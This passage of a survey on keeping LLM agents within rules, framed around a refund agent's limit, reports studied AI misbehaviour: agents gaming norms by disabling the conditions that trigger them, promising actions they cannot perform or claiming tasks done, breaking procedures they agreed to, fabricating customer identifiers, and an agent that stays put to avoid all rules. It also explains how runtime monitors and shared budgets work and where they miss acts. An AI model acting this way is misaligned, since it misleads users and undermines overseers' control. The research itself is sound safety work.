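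Attaching times to duties avoids much of this. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you will see the friend again on Saturday. As of Monday, you ought to help on Friday and ought not to apologize on Saturday, because you can still keep the promise. The duty to apologize takes effect only once Friday has passed without your help and it is settled that you have broken the promise, so it never applies at the same time as the duty to help. This suits an agent whose acts are logged in order. An agent that is still planning a third refund has a duty to refuse it, and cannot treat "pay and report" as its duty in advance.

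Some contrary-to-duty obligations seem to have no order in time. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, discuss a cottage that must not have a fence. If it has one anyway, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea is an exception to the ban and may have a fence of any color. The rule about white paint is a contrary-to-duty obligation, so a white fence inland is better than a brown one but still violates the ban.

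It would be a serious mistake for the refund agent to confuse an exception to a rule with a duty that arises when the rule is broken. "You may exceed the limit with a manager's approval" is an exception, while "if you exceed the limit, tell the fraud team" creates a duty after a violation. An agent that read the second rule as an exception would conclude that it could pay any number of unverified refunds as long as it reported each one. Hatschka and colleagues give the two kinds of rule different forms in their software, which looks for the solution with the least serious violations.

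Splitting the refund automaton's "broken" state into "broken, report due" and "broken, report sent" lets the automaton express a repair duty and brings it to five states. If the shift ends with the report still due, the agent has broken two rules. If every extra refund needs its own report, the automaton must also count the outstanding reports.

### Ranking violations above reward

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) trains agents to follow rules of this more complicated kind. As with a restraining bolt, software outside the agent evaluates the agent's actions. The software translates the current state and the rules into a logic that allows exceptions, and a theorem prover checks whether the rules forbid the action. A forbidden action gets a violation score of −1, and any other action gets 0.

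The agent learns two separate estimates for each action, one of future reward and one of future violation scores. It keeps only the actions with the best violation estimate and chooses the one with the highest reward estimate among them, so no reward, however large, can make it choose an action with a worse violation estimate. The size of the penalty makes no difference, because changing it from −1 to −1,000 multiplies every violation estimate by 1,000 and leaves their order unchanged.

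Neufeld tested this on a small version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can earn extra points by eating a ghost. The rules forbade this indirectly. Pac-Man had to be benevolent, eating a person was not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person. After 9,000 training games, the results over 1,000 test games were:

| Agent | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
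| Trained on reward only | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Trained with violations ranked first | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Trained on reward only, forbidden moves blocked | 46.6% | 0 |
| Trained with violations ranked first, forbidden moves blocked | 86.3% | 0.001 |

Blocking alone prevented violations but hurt the agent's play, because it had never learned to plan around the ban. With training alone, a sixth of the violations remained. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat blue ghosts, the trained agent handled the exception correctly and went back to eating 0.851 blue ghosts per game.

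A strict ranking can keep an agent from doing its task. In a larger maze that required approximate estimates, the agent that put avoiding violations first stayed at its starting point, where it could not break any rule. A refund agent with the same ranking could refuse everyone if it thought that even the best receipts might be forged.

Neufeld describes two kinds of cases the method misses. In the first, two rules conflict and one takes priority. Someone driving a dying child to hospital ought to speed, and the method rightly gives no penalty for speeding. But it also gives none when the agent got itself into the conflict, so the agent has no reason to avoid such conflicts.

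Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another duty has been broken, are the other case. Suppose the refund agent has reached its limit and can either refuse a refund, pay it and report the breach in the same call, or pay it without reporting. Refusing is obligatory, and the agent can take only one action at a time, so the logic forbids both kinds of payment. Both get a penalty of −1. If reporting takes any effort, paying silently then gets more reward than paying and reporting. Neufeld suggests larger penalties for breaking more of the rules, but leaves open whether an agent could learn from them. The problem should be smaller if the report is a separate, later step, because the state could then record the breach and reporting could be an ordinary duty in that state.

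A learning agent can also exploit exceptions. Alcaraz (2026) calls this norm avoidance in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, which builds on Neufeld's method. The agent games its rules, for example by creating a situation where a rule no longer applies. If a company waived the check whenever the courier's tracking page was down, a refund agent might learn to take the page down by flooding it with requests.

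### What a promise adds

When an agent promises something to someone, it takes on a duty called a commitment. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) follows a 1999 definition by the computer scientist Munindar Singh, among others. A commitment has a debtor, who owes something, and a creditor, to whom it is owed. It also specifies an action, a condition that makes the action due, a time window, and what would release the debtor.

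Suppose the refund agent has paid one unverified refund this shift. At two o'clock it tells a customer that if the courier has not found a missing kettle by four, it will refund $60 without a receipt before the shift ends at five. Singh's work and later research on commitments describe the stages that such a promise can go through:

| Stage | In the example |
|---|---|
| Created | The agent makes the promise at two o'clock |
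| Triggered | Four o'clock passes and the kettle is still missing |
| Fulfilled | The agent pays before five |
| Canceled | The agent withdraws the promise |
| Released | The customer tells the agent not to bother |
| Violated | The shift ends and the agent has not paid |

If the courier finds the kettle in time, the condition fails and the promise lapses. The commitment also ends if the debtor cancels it or the creditor releases the debtor from it. An agent that cancels may owe the customer an explanation or an apology, which is another contrary-to-duty obligation.

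At three o'clock the customer with the missing lamp asks for a refund. The agent has paid only one unverified refund, so the limit would allow one more. But the agent has already promised that one to the kettle's owner, so it must refuse. It may grant a new unverified refund only if *K*, the remaining budget, is greater than *m*, the number of unverified refunds it has promised but not yet paid. Here both are 1. If the kettle turns up or its owner releases the agent from its promise, *m* falls to 0 and the lamp refund becomes permissible.

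The promise has therefore added a prohibition midway through the shift that is not in the original rule. Software that counts refund calls would miss it, because the agent made the promise in a chat message, not a tool call. If the agent had already used up its limit when it made the promise, it could not keep both the promise and the rule once the promise fell due. The agent would have created that conflict itself, and Neufeld's penalty does not discourage conflicts of this kind.

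### Promises the agent has no means to keep

Many chatbots run only when a user writes to them. If such a chatbot says "I'll remind you tomorrow", it has no way to send the reminder. Tang and colleagues call a promise of later action an empty commitment if nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry it out. Whether a promise is empty depends only on how the agent is set up, so a checker can detect an empty promise as soon as the agent makes it.

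They gave models 293 requests that invite such promises, for example to send a reminder, watch for an event or remember something for next time. In the simplest setup, the model had no tools and no information about when it would run again. In the other setups, it had basic tools such as a clock, either alone or with a scheduler, a memory or a way to create tickets for human staff.

Four models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, given no tools and no information, failed in 45.9% of responses. Most failures were empty promises, and the rest were claims to have already done the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, mainly because it usually said that it could not do what the user asked. It also judged the responses for the whole study, including its own.

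The failure rate reported for the smaller models is probably overstated. Judged against human labels, the automatic checker raised a fair number of false alarms, and removing them all would leave a failure rate of at least 31.5%. Over half the requests also came from templates the researchers wrote, and these produced more failures. On real commands to voice assistants, the rate was 26.2%.

Tang and colleagues then tried three remedies on the smaller models:

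| Remedy | Change in failures with no tools | Change in failures with a scheduler | Change in wrongly refused requests with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it can remember | −20.9 points | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also instruct it to use the right tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Telling the model about its limits helped only when it had no way to do the task. Some models that had a scheduler still promised a reminder without setting one, and none of the remedies reliably fixed this. The rewriting step leaves tool calls unchanged, so it can only replace a promise the model has not acted on with an honest statement that nothing will happen. This is better for the user, who can then set an alarm, but it doesn't provide the reminder.

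### Agreeing to a procedure and then breaking it

An agent can also break a promise that it could easily have kept. If it agrees to open each of fifty files separately, reading them all in one batch breaks that promise, although it might otherwise have been a sensible shortcut. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) introduces BS-Bench, a benchmark that compares what agents agree to with their tool calls. It covers 2,031 sessions, mostly with six models from 2024 and 2025.

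Shin's main result is that none of the six models followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions under the default wording, "check these files". Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and then used the batch tool every time. When the prompt explicitly forbade batch reading, four of the six models complied in 90% to 100% of sessions, while Llama 3.3 complied in 10% and GPT-4o never did. The result therefore depends heavily on how clearly the user states the procedure. A single correction also fixed the behavior in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it.

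Compliance varied just as much between tasks. The models followed an instruction to record a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions, but followed an instruction to find and mask personal data before analyzing it in only 4%. The masking task had no batch tool, so a tempting shortcut cannot explain the low compliance there. Where a batch tool was available, removing it raised compliance from 0% to 74.7%.

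Shin attributes the gap between a model's words and actions to training that rewards what the model writes and ignores what it does. Shin proves that if the reward depends only on text, policies that behave differently can earn the same reward, and concludes that the gap is inevitable. The proof supports only the weaker claim that such a reward gives the model no reason to prefer keeping its word. Whether the model breaks its word then depends on other influences, such as which method takes fewer steps. The argument also does not apply to training that rewards the tool calls themselves.

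People did not spot the problem from the agent's replies alone. A majority vote among nine raters who saw only the text identified none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied.

### Keeping to a story for a hundred turns

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, study commitments that have to last much longer. Their benchmark, NCP-Bench, consists of 100 interactive stories based on film plots. A language model narrates, and another model plays a character who tries to skip ahead or contradict the plot. Each story comes with three kinds of commitment:

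- invariants, such as that the player stays undercover until exposed;
- orderings, such as that the betrayal comes after the alliance;
- achievements, such as that the player obtains the evidence.

The narrator's own statements also restrict what it may say later. Once it has said that a door is locked, nobody may simply walk through it. Another model keeps a list of such facts and ends the run at the first confirmed contradiction or after 100 turns.

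GPT-5.2, the best of six narrators, survived 20 turns in 42% of stories, which corresponds to losing about 4% of the remaining runs at each turn. The most common failure was contradicting an established fact. These constraints built up during the story, and GPT-5.2 broke them in 40% of its runs and other models in up to 68%. The models broke commitments fixed at the start less often, in 24% to 54% of runs.

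GPT-5.2 lasted 33 turns on average but covered only 10% of the plot, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lasted 16 turns and covered 15%. A narrator that makes little happen can last longer because it has fewer chances to contradict itself.

Difficult players cause only part of the problem. GPT-4o-mini lasted 46 turns with cooperative players, compared with 22 with difficult ones, but 81 of 100 cooperative runs still ended in a contradiction. Adding a memory system that summarizes earlier events cut the share of runs with broken commitments from 26% to 4%, but raised the share in which the narrator ignored what the player had just done from 13% to 38%. Ma and colleagues suspect that the summaries kept the plot but lost the details of the player's actions.

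### Who may release an agent from a promise

An agent that serves a whole team also has to know who can release it from a promise. If it has promised Alice to book a room, Alice can release it, but on Singh's account a colleague, even a senior one, normally cannot. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen et al., 2026) tests this in 1,440 scripted workplace chats with six models. In each chat, the agent promises to do something once a condition holds. Alice, her manager, a colleague or a bot might then cancel the request, and the condition later comes true.

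The agent can err by acting on a promise after Alice has released it, or by dropping a promise because someone without the authority told it to. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the action in 69% of runs after Alice had canceled it. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway when the condition came true. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never acted after Alice canceled, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague told it to. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise at a colleague's word in 83% of runs.

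Whether the second behavior is an error depends on the workplace, since in many teams a colleague's "don't bother" would be enough. Wei and colleagues left managers' cancellations out of most scores when the agent had no policy on who could cancel, because no single answer was right. Some cancellations by colleagues may also have no single right answer. After they added a paragraph saying that only the requester or someone the requester named could cancel, GPT-6.1 Sol almost never dropped a promise because someone else told it to.

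A clearer failure occurred when Alice canceled and a colleague then told the agent to go ahead. Without the policy, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in 67% to 100% of runs. The sixth, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 8%.

The policy did not stop the smaller models from acting on promises that Alice had released. Reminding a model who it had made the promise to could make this worse. With a reminder on every turn, Gemma-4-12B carried out released promises in 74% of runs, up from 53%, apparently because the reminder still listed the promise as open. When the reminder also recorded the release, the rate fell to 32%.

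Wei and colleagues then let five of the models keep their own record of promises, which the software showed them after every message. Without the policy, keeping a record reduced how often Qwen3.5-9B acted on released promises from 67% of runs to 6%. But when someone without the authority to cancel a promise tried to do so, the models recorded the cancellation in 42% to 85% of runs and then dropped the promise. With both the record and the policy, the smaller OpenAI model GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of cases correctly, up from 49% with the policy alone. The other four models improved by 4 to 10 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

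## Keeping the count outside the model

In the last experiment, models that kept their own record of promises often recorded cancellations that should not have counted. A company can instead have ordinary software keep the record. This monitor counts unverified refunds and blocks the request for a third before it reaches the payment system, regardless of the model's own count.

### One call, step by step

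Suppose the log shows one unverified refund this shift, and the agent proposes to pay $40 for the missing lamp. The monitor then does the following:

1. It intercepts the call before the payment system receives it.
2. It labels the event. The log contains no completed check for this order, so the call is an unverified refund.
3. It adds the event provisionally to the history and checks whether the longer history is still allowed. Two unverified refunds are.
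4. It lets the call through and raises its count from one to two.

If the agent proposes another unverified refund, allowing it would raise the count to three. The monitor blocks the call, returns the reason to the agent and leaves the count at two.

If the monitor raises the count only after a payment is confirmed, it misses any payment that went through even though the call timed out. If it raises the count before the call, it may count a payment that failed, but it never undercounts, so this is safer if the company wants to limit its losses. The monitor must also handle one call at a time, or two calls could each pass while the count is still one.

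### What stopping an agent can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules software can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. The software runs what Schneider calls a security automaton alongside the program, and stops the program if the automaton has no transition for the next step. One of his examples uses an automaton with two states to forbid sending messages after reading a file.

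Schneider proved that such software can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a run can break only at a definite point and cannot then repair. "At most two unverified refunds" is a safety property because a run breaks it at the third unverified refund, and the monitor can stop the agent just before that. "The agent must eventually notify the customer" is not a safety property, because the agent could still send the notice however long it has waited. It never reaches a point where it has broken the rule, and stopping it would only prevent it from sending the notice.

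In Schneider's example, a customer pays a shop for a service. An automaton can block the shop from doing anything except serving that customer, but it can't make the shop serve them. Similarly, after an unverified refund, a monitor could refuse every call except the one that sends a note to the fraud team. The agent could not move on to other work until it sent the note, but it could still stop without sending it.

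Deadlines help only if the monitor controls what they measure. It can enforce "within ten tool calls" by blocking the eleventh. "Within an hour" is also a safety property, but the monitor can't enforce it or "before the shift ends" this way because it can't stop the clock. The simplest remedy is for the software to send the note itself. A monitor that can add actions as well as block them can enforce some rules that Schneider's cannot.

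The monitor also cannot enforce an average limit across shifts, because it has data from only one shift, but it can enforce the stricter limit of two per shift.

Most monitors for language-model agents refuse a call and let the agent continue. According to Schneider, letting a monitor choose between refusing a call and stopping the agent does not change which rules it can enforce.

### Where five systems would keep the count

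Agent-C (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*) gives the rules and the extended history to a solver, a program that tests whether logical formulas can all be true together. Kekatos and colleagues used MonPoly, an existing monitor for first-order temporal logic, which can compare names, amounts and times across events. In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes new rules for each task, and an automaton enforces them.

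The other two systems keep explicit records. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) treats permissions as something the agent uses up. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) stores the records the agent has read and checks proposed changes against them.

| System | What its rules can express | Where the refund count would be | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Order of calls, with conditions on inputs, earlier results and stored data | In the company's database | After every permitted call, the agent can still finish within the rules |
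| MonPoly | Order, time windows, counts and matching names | In the monitor, calculated from the log | An alarm whenever the log satisfies the formula for a breach |
| Sapien | Permitted sequences of calls, with conditions on their arguments | In the automaton's state, for one task | No call outside the permitted sequences |
| Agenra | Number of uses, permitted recipients and the origin of data | In a counter attached to the permission | Machine-checked proofs about the part that decides on calls |
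| LedgerAgent | Conditions on records the agent has read | In a record that the agent must read again after each refund | A check before each change, without a proof |

These guarantees assume that the tools, the labels and the surrounding software work as described.

In MonPoly's notation, the refund rule takes one line. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule against adjusting a device three times within six hours. With the names and the period changed, it becomes:

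`(c <- CNT r; s (ONCE unverified(s, r))) AND c >= 3`

Here `unverified(s, r)` means that the agent paid unverified refund number *r* on shift *s*. `ONCE` collects all such refunds so far, and `CNT r; s` counts them separately for each shift. The formula describes a breach, so MonPoly raises an alarm when it is true. If the agent pays unverified refunds at 10:00, 12:00 and 15:00, *c* is 1, then 2, then 3, and MonPoly raises the alarm at 15:00. To prevent the third payment, the software has to evaluate the formula as if the proposed refund had been paid.

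The formula counts distinct refund numbers, so a refund and its retry count once if they share a number and twice if they don't. The company can therefore choose how retries are counted by choosing how to number refunds.

To limit unverified refunds to two, Agenra needs only a permission for them marked `quota: 2`. It raises the count before the call and never lowers it, even if the call fails. Changing such permissions can have surprising effects, because Agenra uses the first one that fits. Suppose one permission covers a single refund for a lost parcel, and the next covers a single refund for damaged goods. A manager then widens the first to cover either case. If a customer with damaged goods writes first, that refund uses up the first permission, and the agent must refuse the customer with the lost parcel. The agent could also now give two refunds for damaged goods instead of one.

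Shivakumar and colleagues therefore built a check for whether a revision still permits every sequence of calls that was permitted before. They tested it on 51 revisions they had written, and it approved all 21 that kept these sequences and none of the 30 that did not. An approved revision may still be unsafe, since raising a quota from two to ten also keeps every old sequence.

Agent-C has no counting operator. Its rules can forbid a second refund after a first, but a chain of three steps that all use the same tool does not require three separate calls. The company could instead supply a function that looks up the shift's count in its database. Agent-C's rules can also require a note after a refund. The solver checks only whether the agent could still comply later, so a missing note blocks nothing until the agent tries to finish, and the run then ends with an error.

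LedgerAgent could break the refund rule because its ledger changes only when the agent reads a record, not when it pays a refund. Suppose the agent reads a count of one and then pays a refund, which makes the true count two. Unless the agent reads the count again, the ledger still shows one, and a check for "fewer than two" would allow a third refund.

In Sapien, a rule could list two optional refunds among any number of other calls. But each set of rules covers one task, so if every customer's complaint is a separate task, the count would restart with each customer.

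### How much the tests depended on history

Few of the recorded runs that Kekatos and colleagues replayed could test a rule about the past. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, because the user writes one message and the agent then works alone. Approvals appeared in only 6 of 483 attack records in a collection called STAC and 2 of 571 records in another, R-Judge. Searching the users' messages in STAC found more approvals, but only three came before the harmful step.

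τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, is better suited to such rules. In 1,039 of 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed a record. But τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so Kekatos and colleagues could not measure detection on it. They ran their counting rule only on a short log that they had written themselves.

One of their rules for AgentDojo's banking tasks did need history, because it flagged a transfer only if the payee had never appeared in the account's earlier records. Compared with flagging transfers by type, this rule lowered false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0% of harmless runs, and it also lowered detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless runs, but a larger set of runs from several models also showed fewer false alarms.

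Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, where one rule requires the agent to identify the customer before opening an order. They compared it with AgentSpec, which also uses formal rules, and DynaGuard, a language model that judges calls against written rules. The results for the retail tasks were:

| Agent | Runs that kept the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no monitor | 37.7% | 25.5% |
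| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no monitor | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |

Agent-C blocks every call that breaks its rules, so the 100% is expected. The second column is more informative, because a monitor could achieve full compliance by blocking everything. However, that column leaves out tasks that an agent completed by breaking a rule, so it does not show whether the monitor reduced the total number of completed tasks. On airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C, at 38.7% to 35.8%. Agent-C took an average of 480 seconds per task, compared with 333 without a monitor.

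Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checking whether the rules still allowed any route to the attacker's goal. Sapien ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, depending on the model, while a simple list of permitted tools ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%. On the longer tasks of Toolathlon, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks and the simple list ruled out 32.4%. The comparison doesn't show how much of Sapien's advantage came from using history, because the simple list ignores the arguments of each call as well as the history. Sapien's agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without rules.

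LedgerAgent's gains came partly from showing the model its records. With LedgerAgent, Kimi K2.5 completed 70.6% of retail tasks, up from 57.5%, and the share it completed in all four attempts rose from 24.6% to 41.2%. Success also rose for all three models tested in telehealth, where LedgerAgent had no rules to enforce, although there were only 20 tasks. In telecom, single-attempt success fell for all three models, and Kimi K2.5 dropped from 90.8% to 76.5%. Users can change the records in those tasks, so the ledger may have been out of date.

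### Showing the record or enforcing it

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) separated these effects. Its agents carried out simulated procurement projects in which the user asked for steps out of order, canceled some and mentioned finished ones again. The agent had to perform each permitted step exactly once unless the user ordered a repeat. A language model turned the user's instructions into a state machine, and a step counted as done only with a valid receipt.

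Qwen3-235B, working without step-by-step reasoning, completed 38% of projects without any error when it had only the conversation. Adding an accurate checklist raised this to 55%. Telling the model at each turn what the record implied, such as "already done", raised it to 84%, and also blocking forbidden steps raised it to 98%. In one run, the model read on the checklist that a step was done but repeated it.

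The 98% score mainly shows that the state machine was correct, since an agent that attempted every requested step would score 99% behind the same gate. When the model reasoned before each turn, blocking was no longer significantly better than telling it what to do.

A gate also helps only if the agent often breaks rules that the gate can check. On airline tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the gate raised the 235-billion-parameter model's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no difference to a 35-billion-parameter model that rarely broke the rules. On PM-Bench, where the agent must recognize from free text when a task is due, blocking made the smaller model do worse than with the conversation alone. The software sometimes interpreted the text incorrectly, and the gate enforced those errors.

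### Acts and meanings the monitor misses

A monitor can limit only the acts it detects. Schneider points out that a rule about sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send one. A refund agent, for example, might also be able to issue a voucher, reduce the price of an order, or ask a colleague to make the payment. In the Toolathlon tests, Tiffany and colleagues removed a tool that could run any Python code and required limits on terminal commands, because such tools can do what many other tools do. The agent must also be unable to change the monitor. Agenra, however, does not protect against arbitrary Python code running in the same process.

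The monitor's evidence needs protection too. Kekatos and colleagues found that their payee rule could treat text in a message as an account record. They fixed this by accepting a payee only from the reply to a lookup the agent had made, which left detection and false alarms unchanged. A refund monitor should likewise accept "receipt verified" only from the verification tool, not from a customer's message that looks like the tool's output.

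Some labels depend on what a text means. On R-Judge, where most unsafe behavior is in what the agent writes, Kekatos and colleagues' rules flagged only 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Sapien can use a language model for narrow checks, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. In their worst-case analysis, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker could make any such check pass.

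Simple labels can also fail. Kekatos and colleagues at first recognized approvals partly by the letters "ack", for "acknowledge", which also occur in "Slack". After they fixed this, their keywords still labeled only 47 of 54 tool names exactly right. By contrast, four monitoring programs raised the same 347 alarms on STAC, so errors in applying the formula are much less likely than errors in the labels.

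A monitor also enforces a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. One of Sapien's generated rules required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, but the database listed "London Luxury", so the monitor blocked valid work. Other generated rules left out a tool that the agent needed. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail rules for Agent-C, and the results matched the handwritten version's, with 100% compliance and 42.1% of tasks completed. They tested this with only one agent model, on ordinary retail tasks. A refund rule mistranslated as "two per customer" would also show 100% compliance if compliance were measured against the same mistranslation.

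### The verifier tax

Refusing a call helps the customer only if the agent then finds a permitted way to continue. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, studied this in 2,970 τ-bench runs. Their verifier was a language model, the same one that acted as the agent. It could reject a call up to three times, after which the software accepted the last proposal. The table compares agents without a verifier with agents whose verifier had the written rules:

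| Model and tasks | All successes, without → with | Successes within the rules, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

The "tax" was mainly extra computing, since planning and verification together made the agents process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text while overall success changed little. GPT-OSS-20B almost never kept the rules when it succeeded, even though the verifier reportedly caught 94.1% of its forbidden proposals in retail. Forced acceptance occurred in only 28 runs, so it does not explain these violations.

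A likelier reason is that the verifier did not recognize made-up identifiers. The agent used one in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run without a verifier, the customer declined to give any details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postal code 12345, and the tool accepted it. Sah and colleagues propose having ordinary software check that every identifier came from an earlier tool result.

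They also report that agents seldom recovered after a refusal, with success rates from about 21% down to nearly zero. This mostly reflects weak agents, which seldom succeeded even without a refusal. Across the runs with planning and verification, 18.7% of those with only verifier rejections succeeded, compared with 21.3% of those with no rejections or tool errors.

A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), concludes from this study that a blocked agent will look for a way around the check, but rates the certainty of the finding as very low because nobody has replicated it. The study gives little support for that conclusion, because the agents also made up identifiers when there was no verifier, and they usually got stuck after a refusal.

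A refusal can work well when it gives the agent a permitted next step. In one airline run, the verifier rejected a booking change because the agent had not confirmed the customer's identity. The agent apologized, asked for a passport number or an email address and postal code, and then completed the change. A refund monitor could likewise return an instruction to ask for the receipt or pass the customer to a manager.

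## One limit shared by several agents

The refund monitor worked because it held the only count and handled one call at a time. But companies often run several agents at once, and an agent may start others to do parts of its work. If they share a limit and each checks only its own spending, their combined spending can exceed the limit even when no single agent's does.

### Two valid spends and a broken limit

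Suppose two agents share a budget with 10 units left, and each wants to spend 6. Each checks that 6 is less than 10 and goes ahead, so together they spend 12. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) uses this example to show that independent checks cannot protect a shared budget. More careful reasoning by either agent would not help, because neither can see what the other spends.

A shared count also fails if both agents can read it before one of them updates it. Suppose two copies of the refund agent may issue two unverified refunds between them, and one is left. Both copies read "one left", issue a refund, and write back "none left". They have now issued three refunds, but the record shows zero left, which looks normal. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes this failure for counters that separate computers hold and later merge.

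Heng tested a shared limit on a task from TeamBench, a benchmark for teams of agents. A planner, an executor and a verifier were allowed 20 commands in total. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, using about three times as many commands as allowed. Teams that could see the live count still exceeded it in four of five. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused the 21st command, every run stopped at exactly 20, and average progress on the task did not fall. Five runs of one task is a small sample, but the result is plausible because an agent can ignore a number it sees.

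### One ledger or fixed shares

One remedy is a single ledger through which every agent must spend. Like the refund monitor, it must process requests one at a time. If 10 units remain and two agents each request 6, the first request succeeds and the second fails. Any agent can use any remaining unit, so no units go unused because they were allotted to an agent that didn't need them.

With a shared ledger, agents must wait for the ledger each time they spend, and an agent that loses its connection must stop. Agents that ask early can also use up most of the limit. In *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), four agents shared a $0.05 pool for language model calls and got 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls.

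The other remedy is to give each agent a fixed share, with the shares adding up to the total. Database researchers call this escrow. Each agent can then check its own share without contacting anyone. But if two agents have 5 units each, neither can spend 6, which the ledger would have allowed one of them to do.

If two copies of the refund agent may each issue one unverified refund, and two eligible requests each reach a copy at random, both go to the same copy half the time. That copy must refuse one request while the other copy's allowance goes unused. If a limit of two is split among three copies, one copy gets no allowance.

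No design combines the advantages of both when agents can lose contact with each other. Zhu and Wang prove this for one remaining unit that belongs to neither of two agents. Suppose the agents are cut off from each other, and each must still be able to use the unit. Then whichever agent receives the only request must approve it. If both receive requests, neither can tell that the other has one, so both approve and the unit is used twice. Random choices don't prevent this, because if each agent might approve its request, both might approve at once.

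A company can still divide the limit among its agents in advance and move unused shares between them while they are connected. If an agent loses its connection, it keeps working until its share runs out.

### Delegation moves budget

An agent that hands part of its task to another also has to hand over part of its budget. If it only tells two sub-agents that the team has 10 units left, each can spend 6, and together they exceed the limit by 2. To give one of them 4 units, the agent must reduce its own allowance from 10 to 6 in the same step.

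*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that does this. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 2 units could hand over −3 and end up with 5. Sikaroudi fixed this, and the library also stops an agent with a limit from creating another agent without one. Khan's library uses the Rust programming language to make copying a budget a compiler error, so a program that tries it can't run.

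When the two agents keep their records on different computers, transferred units leave one record before they reach the other, and neither agent may spend them in between. If the transfer message seems lost, the sender cannot simply take the units back, because the receiver may already have them. Zhu and Wang give each transfer a single entry that can change to "accepted" or "canceled", but never both.

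A budget can also grow by mistake when several agents pass their work to one. Suppose two agents ask the same reviewer to check their results, and each passes on an allowance for the same 5 units. If the reviewer adds the allowances, it can spend 10 units instead of 5. In Zhu and Wang's design, the software may combine two allowances only if they consist of different units, and it must remove both from their senders.

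*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) describes a check made before any agent starts. The sub-agents' budgets plus what the parent agent uses itself must fit within the parent's budget, separately for steps, tool calls, text, time, retries and handoffs. In the paper's worked example, the parent is a coordinating agent with 30 steps and 100 tool calls, and its three sub-agents' budgets add up to exactly those numbers. The plan therefore passes only if the coordinator takes no steps and makes no calls of its own.

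Sub-agents can together exceed a shared limit even when each is limited to what its parent has left. Muruaga (2026) proves in *Bounded Agents* that, with such limits, the range of resources an agent can affect never grows as authority passes down a chain. Each agent's ceiling is at most its parent's, and what the parent has already used counts against it. But the proof covers only a single chain. If a parent with 10 units left starts two sub-agents, each can inherit a remainder of 10. Unless they record their spending in the same place, they can spend 12 units between them without either exceeding 10.

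### The payment that arrived late

Correct shares can still fail when a reply goes missing. In Zhu and Wang's main example, a company grants two payments, and a coordinator gives one to agent A and one to agent B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends a payment request, but the reply never arrives.
3. The coordinator waits, assumes that A has failed, and takes A's unit back.
4. It gives the unit to B, which makes another payment.
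5. A's original payment goes through after all.

A grant of two has paid for three, although the shares never added up to more than two.

Waiting longer in step 3 would not solve the problem, because a missing reply still does not show whether the payment went through. Taking the unit back is safe only if the payment never goes through.

Payment systems often let a sender attach a number to each request so that a retry cannot pay twice. That protects against a repeat of A's payment, but B's second payment is a different request with its own number. The company could reverse the third payment, but by then the agents have broken the limit, and the reversal may fail or cost money.

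### Accounting for every unit

To prevent this, the software sets a unit aside before it acts and keeps it charged until the outcome is known. In Zhu and Wang's design, each unit is always in exactly one of six places:

| Place | Meaning for an unverified refund |
|---|---|
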